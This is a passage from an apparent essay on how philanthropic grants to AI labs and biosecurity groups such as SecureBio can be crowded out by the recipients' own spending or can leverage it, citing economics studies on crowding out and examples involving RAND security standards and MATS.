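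Donors who hold lab shares may also hesitate to fund work that would make those shares less valuable, such as a campaign for costly regulation. SecureBio, which also tests labs' models for biological risks, has tried to protect itself from donor influence. The OpenAI Foundation's grant can pay only for pathogen detection, and a separate team with its own budget does the testing. This makes it harder for the donor to influence the tests, but SecureBio also can't move the grant to testing if that becomes more urgent. A restricted grant can still free up money for other work. If SecureBio had already set aside $5 million of unrestricted money for detection, the grant would let it use that $5 million elsewhere.

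### Grants that replace other money

A donor who pays for something a lab would have bought anyway has mostly helped the lab. Government subsidies can crowd out private spending in the same way. Suppose a foundation gives a lab $10 million for security, and the lab then spends $8 million less of its own money on security. Total security spending rises by only $2 million, so each extra dollar of security costs the foundation $5. If the lab divides the $8 million in proportion to its other budgets, about $240,000 goes to other safety work and nearly all the rest buys computing power.

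Now suppose the foundation spends the $10 million on a sewage-testing network that nobody else was going to fund. If a city cancels a small project of its own because the network exists, and saves $500,000, the grant still adds $9.5 million. The security grant would be the better choice only if a dollar of added security prevented at least 4.75 times as much harm as a dollar of added sewage testing.

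Economists have long disagreed about how much government spending crowds out private giving. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian modeled donors who care only about the total amount of a public good. If the government takes a dollar from each contributor and spends it on the good, each gives a dollar less and the total stays the same. Real donors may also enjoy giving for its own sake, in which case they would cut back less.

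Estimates of how much government funding displaces private donations vary widely. Bruce Kingma's *An Accurate Measurement of the Crowd-Out Effect* (1989) found that an extra dollar of government support for American public radio stations reduced private donations by about 13.5 cents. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne's *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011) followed thousands of charities and put the loss at about 75 cents, mostly because charities that received grants did less fundraising, not because donors lost interest.

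Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers compared many such studies in *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (2017). In laboratory experiments, an extra dollar from the government reduced donations by 64 cents on average, while in data from outside the laboratory, donations rose by 6 cents. The results seem to depend as much on the method as on the donors, so neither number can be applied to an AI lab with much confidence.

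Research on companies is more relevant. *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) found that an American programme's research grants to small technology firms replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. But *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed the wider literature and found that only about a third of studies showed public money replacing private money.

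The next table applies some of these rates to the $10 million security grant and compares it with the sewage network, which adds $9.5 million.

| Crowding-out rate | Security the grant adds | How effective a dollar of security has to be |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5%, as for public radio | $8.65 million | 1.1 times as effective as sewage testing |
| 75%, as for charities | $2.5 million | 3.8 times |
| 80%, as in the example | $2 million | 4.75 times |
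| 100%, as for small technology firms | $0 | No amount is enough |

A lab with plenty of cash will probably be near the bottom of the table for measures it already wants, and near the top for a project it has firmly rejected. The donor therefore needs to know what the lab would have done without the grant, but the lab has little reason to disclose this.

Donors can also crowd out one another, but this wastes much less. Coefficient Giving supported SecureBio's detection work before the OpenAI Foundation did. If the new grant saves Coefficient Giving $8 million, it can spend that on its next-best project, which by its own rule should be nearly as good. Crowding out a government is riskier, because a health department may cut its own programme if a foundation is paying for sewage tests. SecureBio hopes governments will spend more instead, and plans to show them what a larger system would cost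 and deliver.

### Small grants that move large budgets

A donor can avoid most crowding out by paying for something that changes how labs spend their own money. Suppose a foundation gives $2 million to a group that writes a security standard, and there is a 5% chance that a regulator or large customer adopts it and that this makes one lab raise its security spending from $347 million to $1,314 million. The expected increase is about $48 million, or $24 for every dollar of the grant. Even with a 0.5% chance, the expected increase would be larger than if the foundation gave the $2 million directly to the lab and the lab cut none of its own security spending in response.

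RAND's study shows that research can influence how weight security is handled. Anthropic's safety policy now refers to the security levels that RAND defined, and so do most proposals for regulating weight security. But labs that name a level don't always reach it, and some of their security spending would have happened without RAND. A donor should credit the standard only with the spending it causes.

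Training can have a similar effect. Coefficient Giving's first grant to MATS, in 2019, was $250,000 for a summer project with five fellows. MATS now trains about 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving chose this example from its successes, so it doesn't show what the average training grant achieves.

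The same leverage could reduce other safety work if a lab takes part of the new spending from its alignment budget. If 10% of the extra $967 million came from there, the lab's alignment research would lose about $97 million. With a 5% chance of adoption, the expected loss is $4.8 million, more than twice the foundation's grant. A foundation deciding whether to fund the standard would have to count that loss as well as the $2 million it could have given directly to alignment research.
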